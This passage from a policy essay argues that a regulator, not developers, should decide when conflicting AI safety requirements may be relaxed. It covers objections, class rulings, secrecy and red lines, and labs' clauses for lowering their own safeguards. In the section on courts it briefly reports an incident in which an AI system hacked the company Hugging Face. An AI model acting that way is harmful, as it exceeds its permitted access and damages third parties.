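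The objection is much weaker for one of an arbiter's two technical jobs, confirming that requirements contradict each other. The regulator's staff would only have to check a proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. A small team could do this, provided that it also examined the world model behind the proof.

Comparing the harm from each relaxation is much harder, because the developer holds most of the data and employs many of the people who can interpret it. But a petition gives the regulator leverage that an ordinary inspection doesn't, because the developer wants the relaxation. The regulator can refuse to decide until it has the test results, the incident records and enough access to repeat the important tests. It could also choose an outside auditor and make the developer pay for the audit.

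Under the September accord, by contrast, the companies hire the auditors. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to do so by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

No one will have a long enough record to show directly that catastrophes are rare, so the developer's engineers would be making a judgement under uncertainty, just as a regulator would. Their expertise is a good reason to give their evidence weight, but it doesn't give them special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept.

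The objection still holds for a regulator that cannot afford staff. The hazardous-materials agency could demand evidence from applicants, yet it granted many permits without evaluating them properly. If a legislature gave AI decisions to a regulator without technical staff, the same thing would probably happen, and the questions would be harder to evaluate.

### Objection 3: petitions take months

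Nuro waited almost 16 months for permission to leave the mirrors off a delivery robot. AI companies are unlikely to accept a similar wait. A draft of the June executive order would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

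The regulator could save time by deciding classes of conflict in advance. Formal requirements make this easier because a formula can define the class. If a shuttle must travel at no less than v, brake no harder than a and stop within T seconds, its requirements contradict each other whenever

v > aT.

For the original shuttle, v is 12 m/s and aT is 2 × 4 = 8 m/s. After taking public comments, the regulator could rule that whenever this conflict arises with standing passengers, the operator may brake at up to 3 m/s², as long as it fits handholds and reports falls. The ruling would cover a second operator that had to travel at 14 m/s and stop within 5 seconds, because it would need to brake at 14/5 = 2.8 m/s². A third operator with the same minimum speed and a 4-second limit would need 3.5 m/s², so it would have to file its own petition.

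An operator in the class could send in its proof and start after, say, ten days unless the regulator found a mistake. This would differ from the SANDBOX Act's rule that silence counts as approval, because the regulator would already have given its reasons and heard from the public.

The regulator would have to define the class carefully. The second shuttle brakes more gently than the ruling's maximum rate, but it needs v²/2a = 35 metres to stop, compared with 24 metres for the original shuttle braking at 3 m/s². A ruling that limited only the braking rate would therefore allow a shuttle that may hit more people in front of it. The ruling should also limit the speed or the stopping distance.

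A class ruling can remain valid after a software update because it depends on the requirements, not the software version. The injury estimates behind it may no longer hold, so the regulator should review them after large changes.

Advance rulings resolve most of this objection, but the first developer to face a new kind of conflict would still wait months for a decision, with its system switched off or running under a temporary order. That delay seems acceptable for a system that could cause serious harm.

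### Objection 4: pressure makes refusal costly

A regulator that refuses an exemption may face an angry company, its investors and politicians worried about foreign competition. RANE argued that restrictions on American frontier models threaten to slow innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. The people a bad exemption would hurt often do not know they are at risk, so they rarely object.

Critics already see signs of this imbalance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the federal framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the public never saw it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 groups signed, warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry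 comes to control its regulator.

Officials can also put pressure on developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from developers because it controls their access to revenue. These concessions might begin with reasonable safety demands and end with limits on free speech. The power to grant exemptions gives an official the same kind of leverage, particularly if the statute does not list the acceptable grounds for granting them.

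Following several precedents would help. An agency can separate the staff who establish the facts from the officials who decide, as the mine agency does, and publish every contact with outsiders. The statute could also rule out a rival's lower standards as a ground for relief. If one ruling applies to every developer with the same conflict, no domestic competitor gains an advantage from it, and foreign developers would have to meet the same requirements to sell in the country.

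These measures would reduce the pressure but not remove it. The trucking agency reversed its position on Aurora's warning beacons within a week of getting a new head, and a president who can dismiss an AI regulator's leaders could cause a similar reversal. But the other possible decision-makers also face pressure, and a developer deciding about its own product has the most money at stake. This objection is therefore a good reason to limit a regulator's discretion, but not to leave the decision to the company.

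### Objection 5: secrets prevent public comment

A petition about a dangerous capability might teach criminals how to use it, and it might reveal a developer's trade secrets. If those parts were withheld, the public might see too little of the petition to comment usefully. The federal vetting framework is the best recent test of how much a government needs to withhold.

The June order called for classified benchmarks to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". The framework that tells companies how to take part is not classified, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The White House finished the framework by the August deadline and showed it to selected companies, but had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White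 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, developers would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, so no single office would be responsible.

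The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that these models do not yet match the top American ones. That may be a sound reason to leave them out, but the exclusion amounts to an exemption for a whole class of products, and the government has not published its reasons.

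Smaller developers could not tell whether the framework covered their models or who the "trusted partners" with early access would be. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' concern that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unanswered questions about it, including which models it covers.

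A developer in this position would have difficulty asking for an exemption, because it might not know which rule to cite. It would also struggle in court, since the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

This much secrecy was not necessary. The 28 groups accepted that the government may withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but asked it to publish the standards, the structure and how the process works. California similarly lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

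An arbiter could divide a petition in the same way. It could normally publish the conflicting requirements, the proof that they conflict and its own reasons. It could keep test results and attack methods secret, and let a few security-cleared advocates examine them on behalf of the people each requirement protects. Once the danger had passed, it could publish the rest.

The objection holds for the few cases where publishing the requirement would itself be dangerous. For example, readers could learn which step in making a pathogen matters from a rule that forbids a model to explain that step. In those cases the public would have to rely on the cleared advocates and a judge who could read the secret file, which is a real loss.

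### Objection 6: some requirements should never give way

In the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, scientists, former politicians and others asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. On this view, a regulator should have no power to relax a requirement that AI not help kill large numbers of people, however good the petition.

Some statutes remove that power. Regulators can never grant small American water systems a special variance from the rules on microbes. The best-known example is the Delaney clause of 1958, which barred food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit applied a similar clause to two dyes that the Food and Drug Administration wanted to allow in cosmetics. The agency had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. The court held that the law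 made no exception for trivial risks.

An absolute ban makes sense when the harm is irreversible, because putting conditions on an exemption or withdrawing it can't repair the damage. A ban also protects the regulator from pressure, since lobbying is pointless if officials can't grant exemptions.

Banning a dye because it carries a one in 19 billion risk of cancer protects almost nobody. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause in 1996. A formal requirement that an AI system have no chance of contributing to a mass killing would be worse, because no verifier could prove such a claim about the real world. The legislature would instead have to set a maximum probability and forbid the regulator to raise it.

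Even very strict bans sometimes need exceptions for legitimate work. Federal law punishes unauthorised possession of the smallpox virus with at least 25 years in prison, but exempts work done under the health secretary's authority. A rule against AI helping with dangerous pathogens could likewise exempt approved vaccine laboratories in its own text, so nobody would need to relax it in a hurry during an epidemic.

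Prohibitions are usually safe to protect together, because an AI system can obey all of them at once by staying switched off. A duty to act, such as keeping a hospital's ventilators running, can conflict with a prohibition, so that the system must violate one or the other. The protected list should therefore be short and contain only prohibitions.

This objection succeeds, but it limits what a regulator may decide and does not show that somebody else should decide the remaining conflicts.

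### The other candidates

The table compares the possible arbiters as they usually work. A badly designed regulator could do worse than its column suggests.

| | Regulator | Legislature | Court | Standards body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Yes, from a statute | Strongest | Yes, but unelected in federal courts | Little | None |
| Reasoned record | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | If it chooses |
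| Equal treatment | Courts can require it | Not guaranteed | Through precedent | Good, since a standard is general | Only among its own products |
| Conditions and follow-up | Strong | Weak | Limited | Weak | Strong, if it wants to |
| Outside review | By courts | Mainly constitutional | By higher courts | Little | Little |
| Speed | Months, or days for a known class | Often years | Often years | Often years | Days |
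| Technical knowledge | Depends on funding | Low | Low | High | Highest |

A legislature has the best claim to settle large questions of value, such as which requirements nobody may relax. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to act because one administration can easily undo another's executive measures. But a legislature is a poor judge of individual cases. Congress created a committee to decide the fate of the Tellico Dam, then overrode the committee's decision within a year. Legislatures also work slowly. Duball reported that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the principles in a House task force's AI report, published less than two years earlier, had been "rendered obsolete".

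Courts are better at reviewing someone else's decision than at making it themselves, partly because they mostly act after harm has occurred. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has called for "robust legal liability" alongside regulation, and the prospect of damages does make developers more careful. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked the company Hugging Face. But a lawsuit about the shuttle would begin with one injured passenger, and the court might never hear from the cyclists whom hard braking had saved. If a cyclist brought the next case, a different jury could reach the opposite conclusion.

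Standards bodies bring together engineers from many companies, who could remove many contradictions while drafting. The AEI is right that such standards can adapt as people learn. But companies can usually afford to send more experts than a passengers' group can. Standards are also general, so the people who write them seldom decide whether a particular operator deserves relief. Standards bodies would be more useful for correcting a specification after the arbiter had found a conflict in it.

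### What developers already allow themselves

Developers know their systems best and can decide in an afternoon. Several have also reserved the right to relax their own safeguards, usually in response to what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must find that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

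Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less careful rival was about to reach the same level of capability, provided it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its revised policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

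A serious argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's restraint may protect hardly anyone, and that company would lose influence over the industry. OpenAI's conditions also resemble those of a good exemption, since they include a public announcement and a test of risk.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has passed that test, and nobody else has a right to comment first or to appeal. The baseline is also weak. If several developers have the same clause and a rival without such a policy releases a model with poor safeguards, each developer may lower its safeguards to just above the rival's level. The least careful company in the industry would then set the standard for everyone, whereas an equivalence test compares the substitute with the rule.

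California's law may make these clauses more important. It requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but a developer that relaxes a safeguard under a clause in that framework is arguably still complying, which would in effect let it grant itself an exemption.

Independent review within companies may increase a little. According to Stan, the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Such a committee could refuse a relaxation that managers wanted. But it would still be deciding on the company's behalf, and the people who bore the added risk could not make it explain its decision.
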